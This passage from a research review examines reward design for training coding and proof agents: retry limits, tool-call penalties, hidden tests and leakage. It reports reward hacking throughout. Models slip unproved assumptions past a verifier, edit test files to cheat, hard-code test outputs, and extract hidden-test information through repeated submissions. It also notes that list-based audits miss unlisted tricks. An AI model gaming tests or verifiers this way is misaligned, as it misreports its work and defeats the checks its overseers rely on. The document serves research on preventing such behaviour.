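Each episode had up to 20 turns, in which the policy could run the verifier, see which parts of the proof had failed, and submit any number of times. Only the best submission counted, and a success on the fourth submission earned as much as one on the first. The only penalty for retrying was 0.25 for resubmitting an unchanged program. A complete proof earned a bonus of 2.

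Ma and colleagues compared the first and last quarters of the episodes on problems kept out of training. DafnyBench contains mostly short textbook programs, while SWE-Proof is based on changes to real Python projects. The last two columns cover only episodes in which the first submission failed:

| Task | First submission right, early → late | Submits again, early → late | Succeeds in the end, early → late |
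|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench, program and hints | 52.8% → 66.9% | 87.6% → 99.4% | 38.2% → 53.7% |
| DafnyBench, hints only | 46.8% → 42.9% | 91.4% → 97.9% | 42.9% → 47.2% |
| SWE-Proof, program and hints | 58.7% → 82.5% | 83.0% → 100% | 27.6% → 89.3% |
| SWE-Proof, hints only | 0.7% → 19.4% | 85.0% → 99.2% | 9.1% → 48.8% |

The policies also became more likely to change the program before resubmitting it, though the figures don't show whether each change was justified.

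Retries were essential on the hardest task (bottom row). About 10% of early episodes succeeded, and more than nine in ten of these successes came after a failed first submission. If every problem had been equally hard, about 95% of groups of eight episodes would have had no success with a single submission and a right-or-wrong reward, compared with about 44% with retries.

Even with free retries, the policy's first submission was right more often on three of the four tasks, and it needed fewer submissions per episode on those tasks. On the fourth, writing hints for DafnyBench, first submissions got slightly worse and submissions per episode rose from 2.4 to 2.7. The policy might have come to rely on its retries there, although the change is small.

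Ma and colleagues also reduced the sparse-signal problem by giving partial credit. Before the episode, they counted the separate claims that the specification required the policy to prove. The score for a submission was:

score = weighted share of claims proved + 2 if the whole proof is complete and genuine − 1 if the specification has changed − 3 if the proof relies on a forbidden shortcut

With partial credit, two failed attempts can earn different rewards, so the policy can learn before it has ever succeeded. Ma and colleagues also trained the same 35-billion-parameter model with a right-or-wrong reward but kept the retries. When it had to write both program and hints on DafnyBench, it solved 71.0% of the held-out problems, compared with 93.5% under partial credit. When it only had to write hints, the two rewards gave nearly the same results, 75.2% and 76.7%. These are the best scores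 from repeated evaluations on fewer than 130 problems, so they somewhat overstate performance, but the larger gap is far too big to be noise.

Partial credit is therefore another solution to the sparse-signal problem. A trainer could in principle combine it with a single-submission limit, but Ma and colleagues didn't try this.

### Does a proof found by trial and error count?

An accepted proof is a derivation that anyone can recheck, and it supports the answer no matter how many failed attempts came before it. So if the verifier is sound, even a policy that finds a proof by chance ends up with a justified answer. This makes formal proof the best case for allowing retries without a penalty. But the policy may not manage without the verifier, which was still available when Ma and colleagues tested their models on other collections of problems.

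The argument also fails if the policy changes the specification it has to prove or uses a command that makes the verifier accept a claim without proof. Ma and colleagues therefore compared every submitted specification with the original and searched each submission for such commands. A submission that altered the specification scored below an honest partial proof, and one that used a forbidden command scored below submitting nothing.

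Before training, between 10% and 45% of submissions on DafnyBench failed the audit, depending on the model. After training, the largest model's rate was near zero. In one episode, the specification was impossible to satisfy. The model identified this and added an unproved assumption. The verifier accepted the whole program, but the audit caught the assumption. On the next turn, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would pass. The search for forbidden commands works from a list, so it would miss any trick that isn't on it.

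For the task of writing hints, Ma and colleagues also rewarded some of the reasoning itself. They took intermediate facts from a known proof, hid them from the model, and checked whether the model's hints were strong enough to prove them. They call these checks hidden probes. The model can't earn this part of the reward with hints that only look right.

Inserting each hidden fact into a loop as one more hint made the probes too easy to pass. A verifier is allowed to assume a loop's hints while it checks that they continue to hold, so the inserted fact helped to prove itself, and programs with empty hints passed most of the probes. Inserting each fact as a separate claim cut their pass rate to about a third of that.

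Most DafnyBench problems ended up with no probes, because the hidden facts followed from the program without hints. Ma and colleagues don't report a run without the probes, so it's unclear how much the probes contributed. A valid proof that takes a different route may miss some probes, though it still gets the completeness bonus.

Another experiment is closer to work without an oracle. The 35-billion-parameter model had to fix a bug in a real project and prove a small model of the correct behaviour. It could run the verifier on the proof, but hidden tests decided whether the fix worked. A helper model filled in missing proof hints. The share of bugs fixed rose from 59.6% before training to 72.5% at best. Without the helper, it went from 62.4% to 68.8%, with no clear upward trend. The training reward also included the hidden tests, so the improvement may come from practice at fixing bugs rather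 than from what the model learned by using a verifier.

### What a submission limit leaves free

In Ma and colleagues' setup, a strict limit on submissions would not have stopped the policy from guessing and checking. The policy could run the verifier on a program before submitting it and get much the same information as it would from a submission. It could therefore test programs until one passed, submit only that one, and appear to have succeeded on its first try.

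The same is true of ordinary coding agents. *ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 software projects to build and allowed between 2 and 18 submissions for each. The agents averaged 138 turns per project, so most of their work happened between submissions, where the limit doesn't apply.

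## What does a model learn when test runs and tool calls cost something?

A limit on submissions leaves an agent free to run as many tests as it likes before it submits. Trainers can discourage this by subtracting something from the reward for every test run, web search or other tool call. In the simplest version, every call has the same price c, so a policy that makes n calls earns:

reward = (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) − c × n

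Under this reward, a call is worth making only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than c. A test can do that only by exposing a mistake that the policy then fixes. So the policy should run a test when:

chance that the answer is wrong × chance that the test exposes the mistake × chance that the policy then fixes it > c

### The same price for careful and blind tests

Suppose the tests in the bill-splitting task catch every wrong edit. A guesser's edits are right 20% of the time and a solver's 80% of the time, and for both, a second try is as likely to be right as the first. Testing the first edit and retrying if it fails raises the chance of ending with a correct edit by 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for the guesser and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the solver. Because the gain is the same, any flat penalty per test that stops the guesser's trial and error also stops the solver's check.

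An expert whose edits are right 95% of the time gains even less from a test, about 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.048. A policy that tests until an edit passes needs 1/p tests on average, where p is the chance that each edit is right, so it earns 1 − c/p. If each policy does whatever earns it the most, the average rewards are:

| Price per test | Guesser (20%) | Solver (80%) | Expert (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
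| 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95, without testing |
| 0.20 | 0.20, without testing | 0.80, without testing | 0.95, without testing |

Penalizing each test makes solving more attractive than guessing. The two earn the same reward without a penalty, but the solver earns 0.19 more when each test carries a penalty of 0.05. However, the expert is the first policy to stop testing as the penalty rises, and its single confirming test is the kind a trainer would want to keep. At a penalty of 0.20, no policy runs tests, and the rewards are the same as with a single submission. The solver's final answers are then right only 80% of the time, down from 100% when it tested.

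In practice, a failed test often shows what went wrong, and a solver can use that information better than a guesser can. If the solver fixed 95% of the mistakes that tests exposed, a test would raise its expected reward by 0.19, and a penalty between 0.16 and 0.19 per test would stop only the guesser from testing. But that range is narrow and would differ for every task.

GRPO makes the penalty for each call harder to set, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all eight answers in a group are right, four after one call and four after two, the one-call answers get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, whether the penalty per call is 0.1 or 0.001. The same happens if all eight are wrong, so the policy learns to make fewer calls on questions it can't yet answer.

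### Prices that spare some calls

Researchers have tried to charge only for calls that the policy didn't need. *Synthesize and Reward* sets a budget for each task, based on the number of calls in a reference solution. The researchers trained models to operate 20 simulated services, such as a bank and a calendar, with these formulas:

budget = calls in the reference solution + half that number, rounded up

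penalty = 0.5 × calls over budget ÷ budget

A task that needs four calls has a budget of six. A model that makes eight calls gets a penalty of 0.17, which has a weight of 0.15 in the total reward, so it loses 0.025. A perfect attempt scores 1.3. Without the penalty, the model would risk little by making extra calls and might gain from them, because another part of the reward rises with each required step it completes.

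The extra room in the budget seems to matter. On a benchmark of multi-step tool use, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 29.0% with this reward, 25.0% without the penalty, and 22.4% when the budget was exactly the number of calls in the reference solution. The exact budget also did worse than no penalty on a second benchmark, but better on the third. These gaps could partly be chance, since the 29.0% score fell by 6.4 points when a different model wrote the training data. The method also needs a reference solution to determine how many calls the task takes.

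Lan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *LightSearcher*, get by without one. They trained models to answer questions with a search tool, and recorded the fewest searches that had ever led to a right answer to each question during training. Only searches beyond that number reduce the reward:

reward for a right answer = 0.5 × accuracy + 0.5 × e^(−0.75 × extra searches)

Accuracy is F1, which measures how closely an answer's words match the reference answer, and an answer counts as right if it scores at least 0.8. A perfect answer earns 1 with no extra searches, 0.74 with one and 0.61 with two. A wrong answer earns only the accuracy part of the reward, however many searches the model made, so the reward doesn't discourage extra searches on questions the model keeps getting wrong.

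This can still discourage useful searches. Suppose one search has been enough before, and the model is right 60% of the time after one search and 75% after two. If wrong answers earn nothing, the average reward is 0.60 for stopping after one search and 0.55 for searching again. The second search would have to raise accuracy above 81% to earn more than stopping.

A lucky guess can also permanently lower the record. Under Lan and colleagues' settings, the model attempts each question about 120 times during training. If each attempt has a 2% chance of skipping the search and guessing right, there is a 91% chance that at least one will do so. After that, every attempt that looks up the answer is penalized for its searches.

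Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, reduce the price on hard questions. Their models could search Wikipedia and run Python code. They multiply an attempt's reward by:

d + (1 − d) × e^(−extra calls)

Here d is the share of the group's attempts that are wrong, and extra calls are those beyond the fewest that any right attempt in the group used. If 12 of 16 attempts are right, two extra calls cost a right answer 65% of its reward. If only two of 16 are right, the same two calls cost it 11%. Wrong answers earn zero either way. (One quirk is that a badly formatted attempt starts at −1, so extra calls make its penalty smaller.)

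### Why models stop using their tools

The main danger with any of these penalties is tool avoidance, in which the policy stops making calls it needs. Chen and colleagues attribute this to strong penalties early in training, before the policy has learned to use its tools well.

Their measurements show that using tools can lower a model's accuracy before training. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 52.6% on five maths benchmarks without tools, but only 45.5% when they prompted it to use them. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy fell from 90.2% to 64.6%. A penalty on tool calls adds to the incentive to avoid tools, even if the model could eventually have learned to use them well.

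Once the policy has moved away from tool use, it may not return, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that it samples. If 1% of attempts use a tool, only 15% of groups of 16 attempts will include one that does, and that attempt must also succeed before training can reinforce it.

The usual example is OTC, a 2025 method whose reward combines correctness with the number of tool calls. Chen and colleagues warn that penalties like OTC's can make models avoid tools, but they didn't test it. Lan and colleagues tested it and found that it searched less than most of the other methods but was also less accurate.

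They saw the same thing with their own price. Their full method also gives the model advice during training. Every five steps, a language model compares good and bad attempts and writes guidelines, which go into the prompt along with an example of a successful attempt. Lan and colleagues removed the price and the advice in turn and tested the results on 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one document:

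| Training | Searches per question | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither price nor advice | 2.16 | 51.3 |
| Price only | 1.03 | 49.3 |
| Advice only | 2.06 | 54.5 |
| Price and advice | 1.62 | 54.1 |

Without the advice, the search penalty halved the number of searches, lowered F1 slightly, and reduced the share of answers that a judge model accepted from 63.1% to 58.1%. With the advice, the penalty removed about a fifth of the searches with almost no loss of accuracy. So the same penalty can make the policy avoid useful searches or drop only wasteful ones, depending on whether it has another way to learn which searches are useful.

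Even the full method may encourage some guessing. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions need evidence from several Wikipedia pages, the model averaged 0.82 searches on the questions it got right, so it must have answered at least 18% of them without searching. It may have known the facts already or guessed, and the reward was the same either way.

Chen and colleagues found that ordinary training produces very few attempts without tools, so it doesn't show which questions need them. They therefore turn tools off for at least two of the 16 attempts in each group. If those attempts succeed, the tool calls in the others were probably unnecessary, but if only the attempts with tools succeed, the calls were needed and aren't penalized. The researchers also fine-tune the model on 10,000 examples of tool use before reinforcement learning, and in correct answers they give extra weight to the tokens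 the model was less confident about.

They compared the result with ordinary GRPO, which had no price on calls. The scores are averages over five maths benchmarks and four sets of factual questions, with accuracy for maths and F1 for facts:

| Model and task | GRPO: score | GRPO: calls | With price: score | With price: calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, maths | 51.7 | 1.13 | 55.0 | 0.97 |
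| Qwen2.5-3B, facts | 36.3 | 2.54 | 42.9 | 2.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 60.2 | 0.96 | 63.5 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, facts | 46.8 | 2.87 | 51.6 | 2.08 |

This is good evidence that penalizing searches needn't reduce accuracy. When the researchers removed only the penalty from their method, the larger model's searches on HotpotQA rose from 1.99 to 3.49 per question, while its F1 fell from 54.1 to 51.2. The trained model also wrote less text than the GRPO version, so it wasn't replacing searches with longer reasoning.

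But the maths results don't support the claim that the model learned when to use its tools. The larger model averaged 1.01 calls on GSM8K, where it had been right 90% of the time without tools before training, and between 0.93 and 1.00 on the much harder AIME problems. It seems to have learned to make about one call per problem, whatever the difficulty.

These studies are also limited in what they show about guess-and-check, because a search engine or a Python interpreter supplies information but doesn't check whether the model's answer is right. A model that skips a search it needed has to guess. Too large a penalty on tool calls can therefore cause guessing, even though it was meant only to remove unnecessary calls.

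### When guesses are almost free

A charge can also be too small to matter. In *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026) set up a programming contest that gives each agent 12 problems and 20 million credits. Writing text uses credits according to the model's commercial price, and running a test uses 10. A wrong submission carries a penalty of 100, which counts only when two agents are tied on points.

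The researchers intended the penalty to discourage random guessing, but it is far too small. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged about 4,100 credits in penalties per contest, for 41 wrong submissions, and spent almost 14 million credits on generating text. GPT-5-Codex made about three wrong submissions per contest, but Gemini still won 70% of the time, mostly by attempting more problems. When Zhou and colleagues gave Gemini single problems with ample credit, it solved one from the hardest level on its 32nd submission.

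A comparison within one model family shows the same pattern. The general GPT-5 model beat GPT-5-Codex by an average of 20.3 points to 8.0, although only 13% of its submissions were right, compared with 68% for GPT-5-Codex. The two models played each other only three times. GPT-5-Codex often tested its code before submitting and avoided problems it was unsure of, which is closer to what a user without an oracle would want.

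Zhou and colleagues also varied the price of a test. When it rose from 0 to 1,000 credits, still only 0.005% of the budget, Gemini's average score fell from 10.7 to 9.7 and GPT-5-Codex's from 5.7 to 4.3. But both models scored higher at the standard price of 10 credits (13.2 and 12.0) than when tests were free. Charging for tests can't explain that increase, so the differences between prices are probably noise from a handful of runs.

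These were 2025 models, and nobody had trained them on the contest's scoring. Such training would probably teach them to submit more often, since many wrong submissions carry almost no penalty and one right answer can decide the ranking.

### Turn limits and the decline of testing

A hard limit on calls or turns is the crudest penalty. Nothing below the limit is penalized, and the attempt ends when it reaches the limit. Chen and colleagues object that this can cut off a sound attempt at a hard problem just before it succeeds. The limit also doesn't discourage guessing by a policy that can finish in time, as the guesser with ten tries usually could.

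A limit may still affect testing, because every test uses a turn that the policy could use for something else. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in real software, allowing 60 turns per attempt in training and 150 in evaluation. The lower limit kept training affordable, and the higher one gave the trained model more turns to read code and check its work.

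The model ran fewer tests as training went on, even though running them carried no penalty. Under ordinary GRPO, it averaged 2.87 test runs per attempt at the start of the first pass through the training tasks and 1.58 at the start of the second. In a version with a dedicated testing tool and reminders to use it, the average fell further, from 2.83 to 1.21.

Tang and colleagues don't establish why. One possible cause is the turn limit, since attempts under GRPO averaged 52 of the 60 turns allowed. Another is that the model was getting better at fixing bugs, which makes each test less useful, as with the expert in the earlier example. But the model was far from expert, since every attempt failed in about half of the groups over all of training.

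Some of the missing tests would probably have been useful. The researchers had another AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, study the attempts during training and rewrite the agent's tools. In response to the decline in testing, it changed the tool that prepares the final patch so that the tool ran related tests automatically and reported any failures to the agent. The share of successful attempts rose by 6% relative to the same model without the change. The comparison used only 184 attempts on each side, and the change included other new feedback, so this is weak evidence that a model can stop running useful tests even when running them carries no penalty.

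To learn whether penalizing test runs discourages guess-and-check, researchers would have to count tests that confirm a reasoned fix separately from tests used to choose among blind edits. None of these studies does so. Tang and colleagues came close, because their final system records which checks the model has run since its last edit and whether each was a real test or only printed some output. Such a record could distinguish one test after a careful fix from ten rounds of editing and testing. But they report only the total number of test runs, so the drop from 2.87 to 1.58 could mean fewer blind retries, fewer careful checks, or both.

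## What changes when the deciding tests are hidden?

Even when training limits submissions or penalizes test runs, a wrong answer that passes the tests earns as much reward as a right one. Hidden tests, which the policy can neither read nor run, are meant to remove the reward for such answers.

The effect of hiding the deciding tests depends on how many wrong answers pass the visible tests, and retries increase that number. Suppose half the problems in a set are easy and half are hard. On an easy problem, each try has a 60% chance of being right and a 3% chance of being wrong but passing the visible tests. On a hard problem, those chances are 2% and 3%. Right answers always pass, and the policy submits the first answer that passes.

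| Tries allowed | Problems with a passing answer | Problems with a right answer | Share of passing answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 31% | 9% |
| 5 | 61% | 52% | 15% |
| 20 | 82% | 60% | 26% |

The policy solves nearly all the easy problems within a few tries, so the answers that pass on later tries come from the hard problems, where a passing answer is wrong 60% of the time. The policy itself doesn't get worse between the first try and the twentieth.

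The second column is also the policy's average reward if the visible tests decide, and the third is its average reward if perfect hidden tests decide. Going from one try to twenty adds 0.48 to the reward in the first case and 0.29 in the second. Hiding the deciding tests therefore reduces the gain from guess-and-check but doesn't eliminate it.

Hiding the deciding tests changes the value of the policy's own checks more. Suppose the policy can write tests that catch every wrong answer, and keeps trying until an answer passes both those and the visible tests. With twenty tries, it gets 67% of the problems right. If the visible tests decide the reward, the extra checks lower it from 0.82 to 0.67, because they reject wrong answers that would have earned full reward. If hidden tests decide, the same checks raise the reward from 0.60 to 0.67.

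Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect of retries on real models by having each one write at least 200 programs for every problem in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. They then ran the programs that passed HumanEval's own tests against a much larger set of tests. Among those programs, the ones from weaker models were wrong more often, mainly on the problems with the poorest original tests.

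More tries can't fix this, because they don't change the chance that a passing program is wrong. If a strong model is right on its first try more often than a weak model's passing programs are right, the weak model can never catch up by retrying. (The limit doesn't apply to a checker that no wrong answer can pass, such as a sound proof verifier.)

Stroebl and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed. Even when they ignored the computation used, the best number of tries was often below ten, and for weak models with a large penalty it was zero. In the example above, if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the net value peaks at 0.43 with five tries and falls to 0.39 with twenty.

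These calculations assume that the chance of a false pass stays at 3%, but it won't stay fixed during training, because a policy rewarded for passing visible tests can increase its reward by raising that chance.

### What models learn when the visible tests decide

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task that shows this. The model must combine all the given numbers into an expression that equals a target. For example, with 2, 3 and 7 and a target of 13, 2 × 3 + 7 works. One file holds the problem and a space for the answer, and another holds the test. The model can edit both files, so it could also change the target to 12 and answer 2 + 3 + 7.

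The training reward depended on whether the test passed and on a basic format check. The researchers also checked the answer against the original problem, but only for measurement.

Of eight models trained this way, two learned to cheat and the rest got better at the arithmetic. The researchers also tried fine-tuning the models on about 15,600 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini before the same reinforcement learning. They kept only examples that passed the test, but about 1.2% of those had passed by cheating. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not learned to cheat without the fine-tuning, now cheated on 96% of problems, while Llama 3.1 8B still hardly cheated. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning, the Qwen model's cheating stayed near zero and it solved about 78% of the problems.

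Training on a weak visible test doesn't always teach a policy to cheat. The policy also has to try the cheat before training can reinforce it, though a few examples can be enough to get it to try.

One part of the study comes close to a controlled test of hiding the deciding check. Khalifa and colleagues trained the contaminated Qwen model with this reward:

reward = 1 for a right answer, 1 − p for passing the test without solving the problem, 0 for failing the test

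Only the visible test counts at p = 0, and only the hidden check would count at p = 1. The researchers tried 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. All three values brought cheating below 20%, and larger penalties reduced it more. The share of right answers kept rising during training. This is good evidence that a hidden check can change what a model learns, since the model, the task and the earlier fine-tuning stayed the same. But the case is unusually easy because the hidden check makes no mistakes and every cheat involves editing a file, which a program can detect.

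Permission to edit tests gives a model much more room to cheat than the ability to read them. To see what the cheating models would do without that permission, Khalifa and colleagues gave them HumanEval problems with up to three visible tests and hid the rest, with no further training. A judge model then searched the programs that passed the visible tests for copied test values or fixed answers. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share it flagged was 3% before any of this training and 38% afterwards. With the penalty, it was as low as 15%.

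Khalifa and colleagues didn't treat every program that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones as cheating, because an honest mistake can produce the same result.

In Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, the gap between visible and hidden tests is larger, and no file editing is involved. One of their experiments used short programming problems with a single test shown in the prompt. The reward was 1 for passing that test, minus a tiny penalty for long code. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model ten times with different random seeds, then ten more times with an added penalty, and tested every resulting model on 60 other problems:

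| Training | Outcome | Runs | Passed the visible test | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added penalty | Cheating | 7 | 90–100% | 2% |
| No added penalty | Collapsed | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| No added penalty | Neither | 1 | 8% | 0% |
| Added penalty | Cheating | 2 | 68% and 92% | 35% and 7% |
| Added penalty | Collapsed | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Added penalty | Neither | 7 | 42–55% | 23–45% |

Jiang and colleagues count a run as cheating if its two pass rates differ by more than 30 percentage points. They label the "neither" runs "alive and honest". That label is generous for the unpenalized run, which solved nothing.

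In the seven cheating runs without the penalty, the model passed the visible test on at least 54 of the 60 problems but passed all the tests on only one. If the reward had been based on all the tests, the model would have received it only for that one problem.

However, the added penalty was ten times the score of a probe and didn't come from hidden tests. To get the score, the researchers show the model its own program, ask whether it responded truthfully, and supply the answer "Yes". The probe then estimates from the model's internal states how likely it is that the program cheats. The experiment shows how badly a visible-test reward can go wrong and that a different signal can often prevent it, but not what would have happened if hidden tests had set the reward.

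In their main experiment, false passes remained even after the model had nearly stopped cheating. An 8-billion-parameter model worked on harder contest problems and could read the tests but not change them. Under ordinary GRPO, between 82% and 91% of its passing programs cheated. The prompt had told it that hard-coding the expected outputs would count as success, so these figures don't measure how often models cheat unprompted. With a strong penalty from a probe, cheating nearly disappeared, and roughly 28% of attempts passed the visible tests honestly. But only about 16% of attempts were honest and also passed the hidden tests, because many of the honest programs were wrong in ways that the visible tests missed.

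### Training against hidden tests

The Surge AI run provides the most complete evidence of how a model behaves when it trains against hidden tests. Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight coding model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 expert-written tasks. In 1,000, the model had to make a specific change to a real software project. In the other 700, it had to produce a result in a command-line environment. It went through the tasks about once, making eight attempts at each.

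The model never saw the checks for the behavior it was supposed to add, or a reference solution. For changes to existing projects, a second group of tests covered behavior that had to stay the same. These came from the project's own test suite and, in about half the tasks, also from hidden tests by the task's author. The reward was:

reward = share of the requested behavior's checks passed, if all tests of existing behavior pass; otherwise 0

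An attempt that meets 3 of 12 checks gets a reward of 0.25. One that meets all 12 but fails even one test of existing behavior gets 0, so the model can't increase its reward by breaking existing features to add new ones. The command-line tasks had no tests of existing behavior, and their reward was just the share of checks passed.

Like Ma and colleagues' partial credit for unfinished proofs, this reward lets the policy learn even when no attempt fully succeeds. But it also rewards guesses that are partly right. Suppose the bill-splitting task had three hidden checks, for 100, 90 and 101 cents split among three people. The tenth edit, which hands out at most one leftover cent, would pass the first two and score 0.67. A proper fix would score higher, so training would still favor it, but by a smaller margin than under an all-or-nothing reward.

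The trained model then did better on all six benchmarks that the researchers tried:

| Benchmark | Before | After | 95% interval for the gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real projects) | 60.1% | 64.8% | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE (new features in real projects) | 31.0% | 43.4% | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 67.4% | 82.0% | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 (harder ones) | 1.4% | 12.1% | 2.5 to 20.8 |
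| Terminal-Bench 4 (a revision of 3) | 0% | 7.6% | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon (complete systems) | 5.0% | 25.0% | −3.2 to 42.3 |

Three of the six intervals include zero, and each score after training comes from a single run. Scores can vary a fair amount between runs. For example, the untrained model scored 31.0% on DeepSWE's public leaderboard but 26.5% when Surge AI ran it with the same agent software. Still, the gains as a whole are unlikely to be chance. Across the five independent sets of tasks, the average gain was 7 points, with an interval from 3 to 11.

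The trained model's median run also got shorter, falling from 150 steps to 98 on DeepSWE and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3. If the model had only learned to try more things, its runs would probably have become longer. But a step can contain any amount of private reasoning, so the step count doesn't rule out trial and error within that reasoning.

To find out what training had changed, Mehta and colleagues read pairs of runs in which the untrained model failed a task and the trained one solved it. Both models tested their work often, but they tested different things. One task required a programming language to support default parameter values in both named and unnamed functions. The untrained model wrote code that handled only unnamed functions and tested it only on those. The trained model started from the specification's example of a named function, then tried several other forms, including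 some that could have shown it had misread the requirement.

A model that can run the deciding tests gains little from working out what else the specification implies, but when those tests are hidden, it has to predict what they contain, and the specification is its best guide. In attempts where the model tests its code against the specification, it finds more of its mistakes. Those attempts score higher than the rest of their group, so training reinforces the testing along with the code.

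The trained model showed similar care in other pairs. When asked to stop a website's pages from shifting as they loaded, it first listed what had to stay, while the untrained model deleted two components it was supposed to keep. In another task, the trained model checked a hardware design by writing a separate emulator and comparing the two instruction by instruction. Checks like these would support an answer even without an oracle.

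The explanation is plausible but untested. Mehta and colleagues didn't train a version of the model on the same tasks with the deciding tests visible, so the gains could come from the tasks themselves, the partial credit, or the rule about existing behavior. They point out that hidden graders are common in this kind of training, and they consider the long lists of separately checked requirements to be the special feature of their tasks.

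The benchmark scores are better evidence than the paired runs, because the researchers picked those runs from newly solved tasks while testing their own company's data. The agents could not see the deciding tests, so the scores show that the model got more answers right without access to them, but not why it improved.

### How hidden tests leak

A hidden test stays useful only while the policy has little information about it, and every verdict reveals some. A pass/fail verdict reveals at most one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question, but an agent can gain much more information over many submissions.

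Suppose a competition hides 1,000 yes-or-no labels and tells entrants only whether a submission got more than half right. Someone submits 100 sets of random answers, reverses every answer in the sets that scored below half, and then takes a majority vote on each label. The combined answers will match about 60% of the hidden labels, or about 69% with 400 random submissions. The same person would still be right only half the time on new questions.

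*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies this problem on Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions. Kaggle limits how often people can submit and how precisely it reports scores, and it bases the final ranking on a second hidden set of data. Blum and Hardt showed that the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. Their alternative reports a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score.

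In the example, an entrant whose best score is 50% might have to beat it by five percentage points. Only about one random submission in a thousand would do so, and the rest would reveal almost nothing. With this rule, the error bound grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions. Increasing submissions from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the bound by about 1.3, while the error of an ordinary leaderboard could grow tenfold.

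The rule works because it limits how many different sequences of feedback an entrant can receive. Blum and Hardt took inspiration from work by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues on the broader problem of answering many questions from one hidden sample when each question depends on earlier answers. That problem is much harder, since under a standard assumption no efficient method can accurately answer many more than n² such questions from a sample of n. A leaderboard avoids this difficulty because it only needs to track the best score.

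Blum and Hardt found little overfitting to the public scores in submissions to a real Kaggle competition, so leakage isn't inevitable. Their method also produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's. Their worst results came from a deliberate attack. But reinforcement learning can produce the equivalent of an attack without anyone planning it, because extracting information about the tests raises the reward. METR has caught GPT-5.6 Sol using intermediate submissions to extract such information.

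How much hidden tests reveal depends on the form of the feedback. If an agent sees only "failed" until it succeeds, and success ends the episode, it learns only that its earlier answers were wrong. This reveals little about what the tests contain, although the agent can still use them to guess and check. Reporting the number of tests passed reveals much more. An agent could submit a bill-splitting function that crashes on purpose whenever more than one cent is left over. If the number of passed tests drops from five to three, two of the hidden tests use such bills.

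Some benchmarks therefore limit both the number of submissions and the detail of the feedback. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested agents on short problems in deliberately obscure programming languages. Agents could run their own programs without limit, but they had only three submissions per problem, and each returned only how many of six hidden tests had passed. The third result comes too late to use, so the useful feedback on each problem has at most 49 possible combinations, or less than six bits.

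Even this little feedback can help in a legitimate way. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote a program by hand in Brainfuck, a language with very few commands, and the program failed the hidden tests. The failure showed that writing the code by hand wasn't working, without revealing the answer. The agent then wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck code, and the result passed all six tests.

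Sharma and colleagues also varied how many times agents could run their own programs before submitting. More runs helped Claude Opus 4.6 but left the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 near zero. Agents saw only a program's output and any errors, so they still had to decide what to try and whether the output was right. Hiding the deciding tests probably does little for a model that can't yet make those judgments.

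*Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives agents no test results. The agents build a complete piece of software from a written description and submit it once. The hidden tests run in a separate container with no network connection, where the agent can't read or alter them. The best combination of model and agent software, GPT-6 Astra with Codex, solved 15 of 17 tasks.

Across all 18 combinations, 121 runs received a full set of test results and failed, and 95 of these had passed at least 90% of the tests. So agents can get most of a specification right without seeing the deciding tests. But agents also have the most to gain in runs like these from extracting a hint about which tests failed.

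Even if the policy never sees a verdict, each weight update passes on a little information about the tests, so a model trained on the same tasks hundreds of times could memorize what those tests check. Surge AI's model attempted each task only about eight times and then improved on benchmarks with different tasks, so memorized tests can't explain its gains. A policy could still learn what test writers tend to check in general and neglect everything else, and benchmarks graded by similar tests wouldn't reveal this.

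### When hidden tests reject correct work

Hidden tests can also reject correct solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of 500 bug fixes and other changes to real software. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. These problems weren't typical, since faulty tests can cause models to keep failing. But even if the other 362 had no faults, at least 16% of the collection would be affected.

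Besides adding noise to the reward, a faulty hidden test can teach the policy to guess what the test writer had in mind. Suppose the description of the bill-splitting task didn't mention who should get the leftover cents, but the hidden tests required them to go to the people at the top of the list. A function that gave them to the people at the bottom would satisfy the description but receive no reward. If half of a group's attempts chose the top and half the bottom, GRPO would give the first half +1 and the second half −1, although both had done equally good work.

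If the policy also had a second submission, its best strategy would be to guess and check, trying the top of the list first and then the bottom if that failed. Reasoning about the description could not do better, because the description doesn't contain the answer.

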